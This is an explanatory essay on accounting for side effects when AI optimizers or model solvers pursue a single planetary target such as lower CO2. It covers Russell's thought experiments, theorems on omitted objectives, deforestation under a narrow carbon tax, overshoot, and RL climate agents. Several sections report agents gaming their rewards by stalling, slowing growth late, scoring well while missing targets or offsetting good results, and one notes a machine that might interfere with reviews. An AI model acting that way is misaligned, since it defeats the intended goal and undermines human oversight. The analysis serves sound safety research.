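# Accounting for side effects when an AI pursues a single planetary goal

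## Single global targets and the effects they leave out

Side-effect accounting means finding, measuring and weighing the changes an action causes besides the intended one. Governments already do some of this for dams, drugs and taxes. It gets much harder when an AI system pursues one goal for the whole planet, such as less carbon dioxide in the air, a lower average temperature or less disease. People then judge the system by a single number, while its actions also affect forests, food prices, rainfall and drug resistance.

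A planner might be told only to lower the amount of CO2 in the atmosphere, which has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialization to about 425 today. The planner could close coal plants, cover farmland with fast-growing trees, or shrink the economy until few people can afford fuel. The trees would absorb carbon but also raise the price of bread. The planner would rank these plans only by how much they lower CO2, so the higher price of bread would not count against planting the trees.

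Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, imagines a similar case in *Human Compatible* (2019). People ask a superintelligent machine to reverse the ocean acidification caused by dissolved CO2. The machine develops a catalyst for a very fast reaction between ocean and air that restores the oceans' old pH. The reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and humanity slowly asphyxiates.

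The story's physiology is a little off. If a quarter of the oxygen were gone, people at sea level would get about as much as people in Bogotá, at 2,600 metres, get now. Residents of La Paz, another thousand metres up, would get less than people in any permanent town on Earth do today. The corrected story may be more useful, because the pH target is fully met and most people get by, but those who live at the highest altitudes are harmed.

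Russell also gave a CO2 version in a 2019 BBC interview, which Wells reported in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?* A machine is told to return CO2 to its pre-industrial level, and the easiest way is to get rid of the people. If killing is forbidden, the machine persuades people to have fewer children, which has the same result more slowly. In the book's health version, a machine told to cure cancer quickly gives tumours to everyone alive, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. No AI system has done anything like this. The stories are arguments, and their strength depends on whether the mechanism behind them is sound.

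### Optimizers, rewards and omissions

An optimizer is any procedure that searches possible actions for those that score best on a given measure. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes most AI as following a "standard model" in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually counting later rewards for less. Control engineers minimise cost functions and economists maximise welfare in much the same way. An optimizer need not be intelligent, so even the equation solver inside a climate-economy model counts as one.

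A single global target always stands in for something wider. People want less CO2 to protect harvests, coastlines and lives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines two values for any plan π. G_H(π) is the plan's expected value by the human objective, and G_S(π) is its expected value by the criterion that designers wrote down. The system optimizes for G_S. Modest plans, such as closing a coal plant, may well raise both values. Far from ordinary practice, a plan that raises G_S further can lower G_H. The paper also cautions against blaming every failure on the objective, since a system can also learn the wrong behaviour or carry out a sound plan badly.

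Russell observed that an optimizer will often push whatever its objective omits to an extreme value. Suppose that giving up one more hectare of farmland lets a planner remove one more tonne of CO2, and that farmland has no value in the planner's score. Each hectare given up then raises the score, until the farmland runs out or some other limit binds. A later theorem makes this pattern exact under stated conditions.

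The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would surely understand that it was causing trouble. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell accepts that it would understand this but argues that understanding doesn't help, because if the objective omits the trouble, nothing in the machine's calculation counts against causing it. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell added that two popular kinds of reinforcement-learning agent have no representation of their objective at all. The reward shapes them from outside, so they have no internal objective to question.

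This reply works well against Brooks for a machine that optimizes one fixed number. It is less decisive for systems such as today's language models, whose training also includes a great deal of human writing and human approval. These models can often list the objections to a bad climate plan, but experiments are needed to determine whether that knowledge affects what they do when a score favors the plan.

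*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which virtually any objective that judges an agent by outcomes alone leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, whether designers write the objective by hand or have a machine learn it from data. "Lower atmospheric CO2" is such an objective, since it rewards a lower concentration regardless of how the agent achieves it. A less capable agent with the same target may do no great harm, and the paper concludes that avoiding catastrophe with such objectives requires constraining what the AI can do.

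Russell's only real example at close to world scale is the social media feed. An algorithm rewarded for clicks can increase its reward by showing people what they like, or by changing them so that their clicks become easier to predict. *Human Compatible* lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Russell's later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, makes the safer claim that the effect may be contributing to polarization.

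### Side effects and externalities

AI researchers first studied side effects in small settings, such as a room with a vase. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues (2016) described a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and will probably knock over a vase on the way. They expected side effects to be harmful on average, because the world already partly reflects people's choices and a random change is more likely to make it worse than better. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that a side effect is an impact the agent does not need to reach its objective. Breaking the vase fits this definition because the robot could have gone around it.

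An AI pursuing a planetary goal often cannot avoid side effects. Land used for energy crops, for example, cannot also grow wheat. A broader definition than Krakovna's is therefore useful here. A side effect is any change, good or bad, avoidable or not, that results from pursuing the target but is not measured by it. Closing a coal plant to limit climate change also reduces the soot that people nearby breathe, so an account that lists only damage will undervalue the plan.

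But the broad definition counts far too many effects. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, pointed out to Krakovna that a butterfly's wingbeat may change all of the weather a year later, and nobody would call that a side effect worth counting, whereas steering a hurricane into a city clearly is one. Krakovna agreed that a measure of impact probably cannot be both useful and free of human values. Climate planners face this problem directly, because any serious policy will change which storms happen where, and someone has to decide which of those changes matter.

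The older economic idea of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, covers part of this problem. For example, a power company sells electricity from coal, and a farmer who took no part in the sale loses a crop to drought. The standard remedy is a tax that adds the farmer's loss to the price. The NZ Herald drew the parallel with AI design, and quoted Russell's description of the fossil fuel industry as a kind of AI system, with human components and profit as its fixed objective. The parallel holds for motive, since neither the company nor the optimizer needs ill will to cause harm. It is weaker for the remedy, because a tax requires a harm that somebody has already identified and can at least roughly measure, and nobody in Russell's story had thought to account for the oxygen.

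### What changes at planetary scale

For small tasks, people can patch a bad objective as they go. Russell's example is a self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible. It drives at 180 miles per hour. If engineers add the speed limit to its objective, it swerves through traffic to stay at the maximum legal speed, and it may push other cars aside at the terminal. After enough corrections, the car drives roughly like a skilled person in a hurry. This works because driving has local effects, and engineers can find much of what the objective leaves out in simulators or in millions of test miles with a human ready to take over.

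Russell writes that with a superintelligent system acting on the whole Earth, there are "no simulators and no do-overs". He is right about do-overs, but "no simulators" is too strong for climate, where simulators have decades of work behind them. Still, even a model that matches the past century well has no data on an atmosphere that the planner has deliberately altered.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) notes that decades can separate a climate policy from its consequences, and that nobody monitors many of those consequences. An agent that learns from feedback would therefore have very little to learn from. A global average can also improve while particular regions or income groups lose. And the Earth system has tipping points, thresholds past which change reinforces itself. Russell made a related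 point about AI in a passage that the Future of Life Institute quoted, saying that the risk lies in the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimizer more intelligent than the people who set its objectives.

The intended change is also very large. Returning atmospheric CO2 from 425 to 280 parts per million means removing about 1,100 billion tonnes, more than 25 years of emissions at the present rate. The true figure is higher because the oceans would release some of their CO2 as atmospheric levels fell. Amodei and colleagues suggested giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact on its surroundings, which makes sense for a robot moving a box. A planner that restores the atmosphere would exceed any ordinary limit by succeeding, so the account has to separate the requested change from all others.

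### Two questions for a climate-economy model

Planners test policies in models because they have no second Earth to test them on. Earth system models simulate air, ocean and land in detail but mostly take human behaviour as an input. Modellers supply a path for CO2 and compute the climate's response. An integrated assessment model joins a simpler climate model to a model of the economy, so that a carbon tax alters fuel use, fuel use alters the temperature and, in many versions, the temperature alters the economy. Rudd-Jones and colleagues count twenty-nine such models on a United Nations list. Analysts used one of them, GEMINI-E3, to estimate the emissions that would follow from national policies at the 2021 Glasgow climate conference.

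Modellers can enter a policy and see its results, or they can state an objective and have a solver find the policy. In the second case, the model contains an optimizer in the full sense, and the solver's task depends on which of two questions the modellers ask.

One is the cheapest route to a fixed limit. The modellers choose a ceiling on warming, T_max, and the solver minimises the total cost of cutting emissions:

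minimise Σ C_t / (1 + r)^t, subject to T_t ≤ T_max

Here C_t is the cost in year t, T_t is the warming in year t, and r is a discount rate, which makes later costs count for less. The sum leaves out damage from warming. The ceiling on warming is used instead, and modellers have to take it from politics or science outside the model. They commonly use REMIND, a model from Potsdam, in this way.

The other question weighs costs against damages and sets no ceiling. The solver maximises human welfare over time, counting what people can still consume after they have paid for emission cuts and suffered the losses from warming:

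maximise Σ L_t · U(c_t) / (1 + ρ)^t

L_t is the population, c_t is consumption per person, U converts consumption into welfare, and ρ discounts the welfare of later years. The amount of warming is a result of the calculation. The economist William Nordhaus's DICE model works this way, with damage as a share of economic output that grows roughly with the square of the warming.

The second method's damage term covers only damage from warming. If a measure to limit warming causes other harm, say by turning forest into plantations for fuel, neither formula includes the loss until someone adds a cost or a constraint for it. Rudd-Jones and colleagues observe that any such objective favours some variable, which the modeller chooses.

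### Advice, simulation and control

Current AI research in this area puts learning agents inside the models. Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe two projects in which a single reinforcement-learning agent steered a simulated world towards a future that the designers defined as good for both the economy and the environment. Using a single agent for the whole Earth assumes that everyone shares a goal, so other researchers built RICE-N, in which separate regions trade and negotiate. Rudd-Jones and colleagues want to go further by training agents on historical data to represent real countries.

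The researchers acknowledge several obstacles. A reward can be as crude as a single point for reaching a "sustainable" end state, which leaves out most of what happened on the way. Learning becomes difficult beyond about a hundred variables, and one large economic model has 4,000. Errors in the linked economic and environmental parts of a model compound one another. The researchers think it is easier to recognise a disastrous path than to certify a good one, which suggests that these agents could be modestly useful for identifying paths to avoid.

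All of this work is done in simulation and is intended to produce advice. An agent's "action" is a change to a parameter in a program, and the result is a pathway that a minister can read and reject. A system would have control if its output changed the world without a human decision in between, for example by setting the carbon price or launching the aircraft. Similarly, in health planning, software that ranks districts by expected malaria deaths gives advice, but it would have control if it also shipped the drugs based on its own ranking.

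Limiting an AI to giving advice removes the danger of sudden unsupervised action, but a minister who follows the recommended pathway in good faith will still cause the side effects that the simulator left out. Rudd-Jones and colleagues say that a solution can only be as valid as the simulator behind it, and they expect dangerous blind spots near tipping points.

### The order of the accounting

Russell's remedy is a machine that stays uncertain about what people want and uses their behaviour as evidence. Such a machine might well ask before planting trees on half the world's farmland, but whoever answered would still need an account of the trees' effects to answer well.

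Accounting for side effects starts with turning a goal such as "lower CO2" into a quantity with a unit and a date. The date matters because a target that applies only in 2100 permits a great deal of warming in 2060. People then choose a baseline, the state or course of events with which they compare the planner's results. A forest fire counts against the plan only if the forest would otherwise have stood. A deviation measure, d, expresses the difference between the actual world and the baseline as a number. AI researchers usually then add an impact penalty, which replaces the agent's reward R with R − λd, where the weight λ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation.

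Calculation alone cannot set the weight λ. People have to decide how much lost forest a tonne of carbon is worth, or rule out some losses whatever the benefit. Two disputes show what that weighing involves. Mass treatment of young children with an antibiotic prevents deaths but also breeds resistant bacteria. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, but it could also shift rainfall patterns. Both examples come from human planning, so they bear on AI only by analogy.

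Weighing the losses carefully doesn't settle who has the right to accept them on behalf of those who will bear them. If an AI agent will draw up or carry out the plan, engineers have to test the agent where mistakes do little harm and limit how hard it pursues the target, because every earlier step will have left something out.

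## Choosing what the target counts and when it is scored

Anyone giving an optimizer the goal "lower CO2" has to decide which CO2 counts and in what year to check the total. If the optimizer is a learning agent, they also have to decide how often to reward it along the way. In published models, each of these choices has been enough to turn a sensible climate goal into a plan that partly defeats it. Several of those models contain no AI, only solvers that balance markets or minimise costs.

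### A tax on smokestacks but not on forests

Wise, Calvin and colleagues (2009), in *The Implications of Limiting CO2 Concentrations for Agriculture, Land Use*, tested the same climate limits under two different carbon taxes. Their integrated assessment model, MiniCAM, divides the world into 14 regions and runs from 1990 to 2095 in 15-year steps. At each step it finds the prices at which supply meets demand in every market for energy, crops and land. Landowners tend to use land in whatever way pays best, so when rents rise, farms and plantations spread into previously unmanaged forest and grassland.

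The carbon tax rises exponentially to bring the CO2 concentration to 450, 500 or 550 parts per million (ppm) in 2095. The narrow tax covers only carbon from fossil fuels and industry, while the universal tax also covers carbon released by clearing land, at the same price.

The narrow tax makes energy crops such as switchgrass very profitable. The model treats burning them as carbon-free because the plants took their carbon out of the air as they grew. If a power station also captures the CO2 and stores it underground, it earns a credit for each tonne, and the energy system can reach net-negative emissions. The tax charges nothing for clearing forest to grow the switchgrass. It puts no price on the roughly 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon in the world's land ecosystems, which Wise and colleagues estimate would be worth $200 trillion at $100 a tonne.

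In all three narrow-tax runs, energy crops eventually covered more land than all other crops combined. At its peak, land clearing released more than 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year. By comparison, it released about 1.1 billion in 2005, and fossil fuels and industry together emitted about 6 billion in 1990. Clearing peaked sooner under a stricter limit. In the 450 ppm case, land-use change released 419 billion tonnes of carbon over the century under the narrow tax and about 24 billion under the universal one. The difference equals about 1,450 billion tonnes of CO2, more than the total increase in atmospheric CO2 since pre-industrial times.

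Both taxes still met the 450 ppm limit in 2095. Carbon from a cleared forest raises the concentration just as carbon from coal does, so the limit covered the clearing even though the tax on fuel didn't. That tax therefore had to be much higher to make up for the lost forest. The universal tax reached the same concentrations with a carbon price 60 to 70 percent lower, and Wise and colleagues expect total costs to fall roughly in proportion.

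Judging the two runs by fossil and industrial emissions alone would have reversed the ranking. The run that cleared the forests would have come first, because those emissions were lower all century under its narrow tax.

Taxing land carbon as well replaced deforestation with new forest, but it also made food more expensive because forests now competed with farms for land. *Implications of Limiting CO2 Concentrations for Land Use and Energy*, the journal version of the work, adds that people in the model ate less beef. To separate the causes of the price increase, Wise and colleagues also ran a 500 ppm case with the universal tax and no energy crops. Until about 2065, corn cost more in that run than under the narrow tax.

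Later in the century, crops can be cheaper under the universal tax than under the narrow one. Wise and colleagues list higher crop prices among the effects of the universal tax, but their figures for wheat in the 450 ppm case suggest the opposite by 2095. Under the narrow tax, wheat rises to more than ten times its 2005 price. Under the universal tax, revenue from wheat about triples and the harvest is 2 percent larger than in 2005, so the price must also have roughly tripled. Average income per person grows more than sevenfold over the same period, but this average shows little about the people who spend most of their income on food.

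The direction of these results is easier to trust than their size. An earlier study by Gurgel, Reilly and Paltsev projected a similar area of energy crops by 2100 but much less clearing, because it took the land more evenly from pasture and wild ecosystems. The results also depend heavily on assumptions about farming. When Wise and colleagues assumed no improvement in crop yields after 2005, land-use emissions rose by more than 70 billion tonnes of carbon even without a climate policy, and farming took over nearly all the unmanaged land by the end of the century. The model also assumes that every country adopts the same carbon price from 2012, and it does not track water.

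A universal tax would be hard to run because somebody would have to know how much carbon is in the soil and plants of every taxed hectare. This is true whether a government charges landowners when carbon leaves their land or pays them rent for the carbon that stays there. Calvin, Edmonds and Wise (2010), in *Bioenergy and the importance of land use policy in a carbon-constrained world*, judged the policy difficult, "if not impossible", to implement. They tested simpler rules, such as counting only the carbon in vegetation, protecting only forests, or penalizing biomass use. These rules are easier to enforce but leave gaps. A rule that protects only forests, for instance, still lets planters plough up grassland without being charged.

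### When an omitted quantity runs down

Wise and colleagues studied one omission in one model, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked more generally when leaving something out of an objective is bound to cause harm. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each, but physical limits make it impossible to have more of everything. The person gives a machine a score that depends on only J of these features, where J is less than L, and the machine changes the world step by step to raise that score as far as possible.

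Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every unscored feature ends up at its minimum. Suppose the process has settled with some unscored forest still standing. The machine could clear a little of it and use the land to increase something the score counts. That would raise the score, so the process had not settled. The argument doesn't depend on how the machine searches.

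A small example shows how this can help at first and do harm later. Suppose there are 100 units of land, with *a* units under energy crops and *b* units under forest, so *a* + *b* = 100. The land's true value to people is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of either use adds a little less value than the one before. The planner is scored only on *a*.

| Energy crops (a) | Forest (b) | Planner's score | True value |
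|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

The planner starts in the top row. Up to an even split, every unit it converts makes people better off. Beyond that point the true value falls, but the score keeps rising at the same rate, so the planner gets no signal to stop. At 80 units of energy crops, people are only as well off as they were at the start, and once the forest is gone they are worse off than under any mixture of forest and energy crops. Someone who checked early would have seen the score and the true value rise together, and might have concluded that the target was good.

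According to the second theorem, if the machine pushes the score as far as it can, human welfare will eventually fall to or below any given level, however low, provided that two conditions hold. The first is that the states which are both physically possible and at least as good as that level form a compact set, which here means that going far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or worse. The second is that at least one unscored feature can fall low enough. The first condition holds, for example, when features contribute separately to welfare, each additional unit of resources spent on a feature adds less and less, and increasing a feature always takes resources.

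In the land example, returns diminish, but the forest can't shrink below zero, so the true value never drops below 10. The planner destroys about a quarter of the original value and then has no forest left to clear. An unscored quantity such as harvests or breathable oxygen also has a minimum, but people would die long before it fell that far.

The harm also depends on how people value each feature. If the true value were 2a + b, clearing the whole forest would raise it from 120 to 200, and the planner would be right to do it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that driving an unscored feature to its minimum "may not even be suboptimal". There is also no conflict without a trade-off, for instance if planting trees among crops raised the harvest. And when the compactness condition fails, there is at least one incomplete score that a machine can push to its limit while welfare keeps returning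 to an acceptable level. The theorem therefore shows which facts about the world would make an incomplete climate target end in disaster, not that every such target would.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their result with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but score only the first two. True value rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same happens for every other pair of features they could have scored.

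One of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to forbid the machine from changing anything that the score omits, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. In the land example, this rule would stop the planner from doing anything, because every new hectare of energy crops has to replace forest. The rule helps only when there are spare resources, such as abandoned farmland that nobody counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a machine leave a large and partly unknown set of things alone. The impact penalties that AI researchers have developed are attempts at a softer version of this rule.

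The other remedy is to revise the score regularly. At each review, people score the features that currently matter most per unit of resources, then let the planner run for a short time. In the top row of the table, adding one unit of energy crops raises the true value by about 0.11 and removing one unit of forest lowers it by about 0.06, so the planner should continue. At 50 units of each, the gain and the loss are both 0.07, and people should tell the planner to stop.

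This only works if the machine changes the world slowly compared with the reviews and doesn't interfere with them. It must also put everything it takes from the forest into energy crops, without waste. If it might destroy forest for almost no gain, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. In theory, combining both remedies can lead to the best possible state. For a climate planner, though, decades may pass before reviewers can see a policy's effects, and a cleared forest does not grow back by the next review.

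### Passing the limit and coming back

In Wise and colleagues' 450 ppm run under the narrow tax, the concentration rose to 504 ppm and stayed above 450 for the whole second half of the century before falling to the limit in 2095, the year the modellers checked it. The 550 ppm run peaked at just 552. Wise and colleagues left such overshoot for later work but saw no reason why society should have to stay at whatever concentration it had reached. They also pointed out that any goal below the concentration at the time, about 380 ppm, would require an overshoot.

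The least-cost problem described earlier capped warming in every year. Most published scenarios instead set a limit for 2100, or a limit on total emissions over the whole century, which has nearly the same effect. The solver can then exceed the intended level for decades without worsening its score. In *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal*, Rogelj, Huppmann and colleagues (2019) found this overshoot in virtually all scenarios that aimed at an end-of-century goal.

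An AI scored only on the temperature in 2100 has a reason to delay cutting emissions and rely on removing CO2 later, because warming rises roughly in line with all the CO2 that people have emitted, minus what they have removed. A tonne emitted now and a tonne removed in 2090 more or less cancel out in the temperature for 2100.

Discounting then makes the delay look cheap. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $50 in 2025 and removing a tonne costs $200 in 2090. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the later $200 counts as only about $8, so the solver will emit now and plan to remove the CO2 later at four times the cost. At 3 percent the removal counts as about $29, and the solver still waits. At 1 percent it counts as about $105, and the solver cuts emissions straight away. The discount rate is partly an ethical choice, but here it also determines how hot the middle of the century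 will be.

The plan doesn't count the harm from a heatwave in 2060 or from ice that melts and doesn't return. It also depends on people sixty years from now, long after the planners are gone, paying for carbon removal on a huge scale. If they don't, the extra warming will remain. Rogelj and colleagues observe that in these scenarios the best way to meet a temperature limit is to exceed it temporarily, which seems inconsistent with the text of the Paris Agreement.

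Rogelj and colleagues propose limiting peak warming instead. Modellers would make three separate choices: when CO2 emissions reach net zero, how much CO2 people may emit before then, and how much they remove each year afterwards. The first two largely determine when warming peaks and how high it gets, as long as other greenhouse gases fall as well. The third determines whether the temperature then stays level or declines. In their runs, they set net zero for 2050, 2060 or 2070, and varied later removal from nothing to about 11 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. The peak no longer depended on promises about later removal, and the discount rate affected the climate outcome much less.

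A cap on the peak doesn't protect the forests, however, so a planner who picks the right date can still make the mistake of the narrow tax. Rogelj and colleagues found that very different energy systems could remove the same net amount, about 4 billion tonnes a year. Their use of carbon capture varied fivefold, and some used more than 150 exajoules of bioenergy a year, a level at which concerns about water and food grow. (An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules.) For comparison, Wise and colleagues' narrow-tax run for 550 ppm reached about 248 exajoules.

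*Cost and attainability of meeting stringent climate targets without overshoot* (Riahi et al., 2021) compares the two designs using results from nine modelling teams. The first design set a carbon budget for the whole century, so later removal could make up for earlier excess. The second required emissions to stay within the budget until they reached net zero. Limiting overshoot took more investment in the near term but brought economic gains in the long term. This is consistent with the solvers selecting overshoot, because discounting shrinks gains that arrive late. Even without net-negative emissions, some CO2 removal was still needed to offset emissions from sectors that are hard to clean up.

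It is too late for a strict cap at 1.5°C, because researchers now expect warming to pass that level, at least for a time. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (van Vuuren et al., 2025) describes the scenarios for the next international comparison of climate models. In one, warming peaks at the lowest level that van Vuuren and colleagues still consider plausible. In another, emissions fall more slowly at first, and large net-negative emissions later bring the temperature back down. Overshoot in these scenarios is a deliberate choice that readers can see and compare. Anyone who gives a planner the target "1.5°C in 2100" should therefore also state how far warming may exceed 1.5°C before then, and for how long.

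### Rewards for every simulated year

A learning agent usually receives rewards throughout a run, so its designers have to put a value on every year. In *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Theodore Wolf, then a master's student at University College London, tested what difference those values make. He extended an experiment from *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies* (Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues, 2019). Strnad and colleagues wanted to see which policies an agent would find, and did not plan to let it make real decisions.

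The simulated world has only three variables: excess carbon in the atmosphere (A), economic output (Y) and knowledge about renewable energy (S). They change according to three equations:

dA/dt = E − A/τ_A

dY/dt = βY − θAY

dS/dt = R − S/τ_S

Fossil energy adds emissions E to the excess carbon in the air, A, which slowly declines with a time constant τ_A of 50 years. Economic output, Y, grows at a rate β of 3 percent a year, minus damage θAY from the excess carbon. Producing renewable energy, R, builds knowledge, S, which fades with a time constant τ_S, also 50 years. More knowledge shifts energy use away from fossil fuels. Without intervention, the starting state, which represents the present, drifts towards a stagnant economy that runs entirely on fossil fuel. The goal is a state with no excess carbon and unlimited growth.

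Each simulated year, the agent can halve economic growth, make renewables cheaper, do both, or do neither. Its reward for the year is the squared distance between the current state and a very bad one, in which carbon is at its upper limit, the economy is at its lower limit and there is no renewable knowledge. A run ends early if the agent crosses either limit or gets close to one of the two final states.

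Wolf trained four kinds of agent. At first they mostly slowed growth and subsidised renewables together, which is a reasonable way to stay below the carbon limit. But once renewables were well established, the agents began to slow the economy again, even though this delayed reaching the goal. Wolf believed they were staying in the simulation longer to collect more reward.

Strnad and colleagues had foreseen this problem. Both experiments credited an agent that reached a final state with an estimate of the rewards it would have earned afterwards, so finishing early should have lost it little. Wolf's answer was that slower growth also took the agent along a route further from the carbon limit, where it earned more each year. That fits the set-up better than the idea that it slowed growth only to stay longer. In either case, the agents were responding to a reward that included no penalty for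 halving economic growth.

Wolf then added a penalty for intervening. An agent that took one of the two measures lost half of that year's reward, and an agent that took both lost three quarters. Two of the agents, both versions of a method called DQN, learned to intervene strongly at the start and then leave the economy alone, so the late slowdown disappeared. The other two, A2C and PPO, learned to do nothing and never reached the goal.

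A third reward was simpler. It gave one point for reaching the goal, took one away for crossing a limit and was otherwise zero. Wolf measured success as the share of all training runs that reached the goal:

| Reward | DQN | Dueling DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the bad state, every year | 59% | 65% | 12% | 60% |
| The same, with a cost for intervening | 49% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
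| Only for reaching the goal or crossing a limit | 43% | 24% | 0% | 2% |

The zeros in the second row reflect a failure to learn rather than another case of gaming. Under the same reward, the DQN agents scored far higher by acting early than A2C and PPO did by doing nothing. Wolf attributes this failure to poor exploration, because doing nothing gave a higher immediate reward and A2C and PPO rarely tried anything else for long enough to discover the larger reward that came later. Rewriting the target would not necessarily fix that. A designer who sees an idle climate agent has to find out whether idleness scores best or the agent never learned a better strategy.

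The reward in the third row expresses the goal most directly, but every agent did worse with it than with the first reward. A yearly reward guides the agent along the way, though it can also teach unwanted habits. Part of the gap may come from the agents' settings, which Wolf had tuned for the first reward. The percentages also include early, untrained attempts, so they understate how well a slow learner performs by the end of training.

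Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* that DQN agents chose the same mix of actions over the first fifty years whichever of the three rewards they had trained on. About three quarters of these actions were the combined measure, and the rest were support for renewables alone. The agents' choices differed only later, so the advice to act early more likely reflects the simulated world itself, while the late slowdown came from one particular reward. A government adviser could compare rewards in the same way on a larger model and distrust any recommendation that changes with the reward.

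### Later simulations

In *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*, Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024) put several agents in a small simulated world with a shared atmosphere. With a common reward, groups of six or eight reached the goal in more than 90 percent of runs after long training. When one agent was instead rewarded for raising atmospheric carbon, the group almost never reached the goal.

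This experiment also produced a clearer case of stalling than Wolf's. In some of the competitive runs, when the calculation left out future rewards, an agent with the ordinary distance reward earned more by slowing its carbon-favoring rival and staying in the simulation than by reaching the goal. Rudd-Jones and colleagues responded by including discounted future rewards.

In another test, two agents had the same reward, but one suffered less economic damage from carbon. That agent pursued growth much as if it were rewarded only for output, and the pair reached the goal less often. Giving every region the same target can therefore still go wrong, because a region shielded from the damage learns little about its own effect on the climate.

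Two simulations address the problem of a fixed end date by counting later damage. In *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents that represent countries make yearly decisions from 2016 to 2050 and pay for climate disasters, emission cuts and protective measures. The climate model then runs for another 15 years, so an agent can't avoid the cost of damage by delaying it until just after 2050. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models twelve regions over a much longer horizon that includes damage in the following centuries. The 15-year extension takes less compute, but it leaves out anything after 2065, and the effects of CO2 last far longer than that.

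The largest test so far uses GCAM, the model that grew out of MiniCAM. In *GCAM-Gym*, Zhang, Tai and colleagues (2026) had seven systems search for a global carbon price between 2025 and 2060, changing it every five years. The main target was no more than 2°C of warming in 2060, but the score was a weighted sum of four penalties. Warming above 1.5°C counted for 40 percent, with no extra penalty for passing 2°C. Policy cost counted for 30 percent, and unequal emissions per person between regions and sudden rises in electricity prices counted for 15 percent each.

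The reward ranked an agent that always missed the target above two others that often or always met it. The failing agent, trained with PPO, set the carbon price to zero in every period. It ended at 2.26°C in a comparison where higher scores are better, and it scored −0.85 despite missing the target in all ten trials. Gaussian-process optimization, a standard search method, met the target in all ten trials but scored −0.90. A language-model agent met it in six trials and scored −1.05. The highest score, −0.71, came from an evolutionary search that met the target in every trial.

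The PPO agent had trained on a simplified stand-in for GCAM and did not learn during the test, so it may have chosen a price of zero for reasons that have little to do with the real model. The ranking is a fault in the score regardless of why the agent chose that price. The cost term is also flawed because it counts carbon tax revenue as a share of economic output, although a government could return that money to its citizens.

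Even the temperatures are in doubt, because Zhang and colleagues found errors in the software that ran the simulations and read off the results. When they skipped one faulty check, the final temperature for a single policy changed from −0.66°C to 1.96°C. They say that a valid comparison would need new runs on corrected software, because the search methods had been learning from the faulty readings.

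## Choosing the comparison case

A policy that leaves the planet 2°C warmer in 2060 has done well if warming would otherwise have reached 3°C, and badly if it would have stopped at 1.8°C. Any claim about a side effect also assumes a baseline, even if no one states it, and an impact penalty builds that baseline into an AI agent's reward.

AI researchers have mainly used three baselines: the world as it was at the start, as it would be if the agent had never acted, and as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares them in tiny simulated worlds, two of which contain a conveyor belt.

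### Two conveyor belts

In a simulated sushi restaurant, a belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, one square each time the agent acts. The agent earns its reward by reaching a certain square on the floor. It can get there without touching the dish, or it can step into the dish's square and take the dish off the belt. Both routes need the same number of steps.

Suppose the baseline is the starting state. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore it, so the agent loses reward for something the customer did. The agent can avoid this loss by taking the sushi away before the customer eats it, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

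The inaction baseline compares the actual world with one in which the agent never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline fails in a second room, where the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase on the floor counts as a deviation, and the agent keeps incurring a penalty for it.

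Suppose the agent earns 50 points for the rescue and loses 1 point for each step on which its vase is whole and the baseline's is broken. With 20 steps left, an agent that leaves the vase off the belt finishes with 30 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, it finishes with 48. Undoing a good result in this way is called offsetting.

The stepwise inaction baseline removes that incentive. It compares the present state with the one that would exist if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing. The agent receives a single penalty for moving the vase, when it earns the reward. After that, the vase is safe in the baseline too, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

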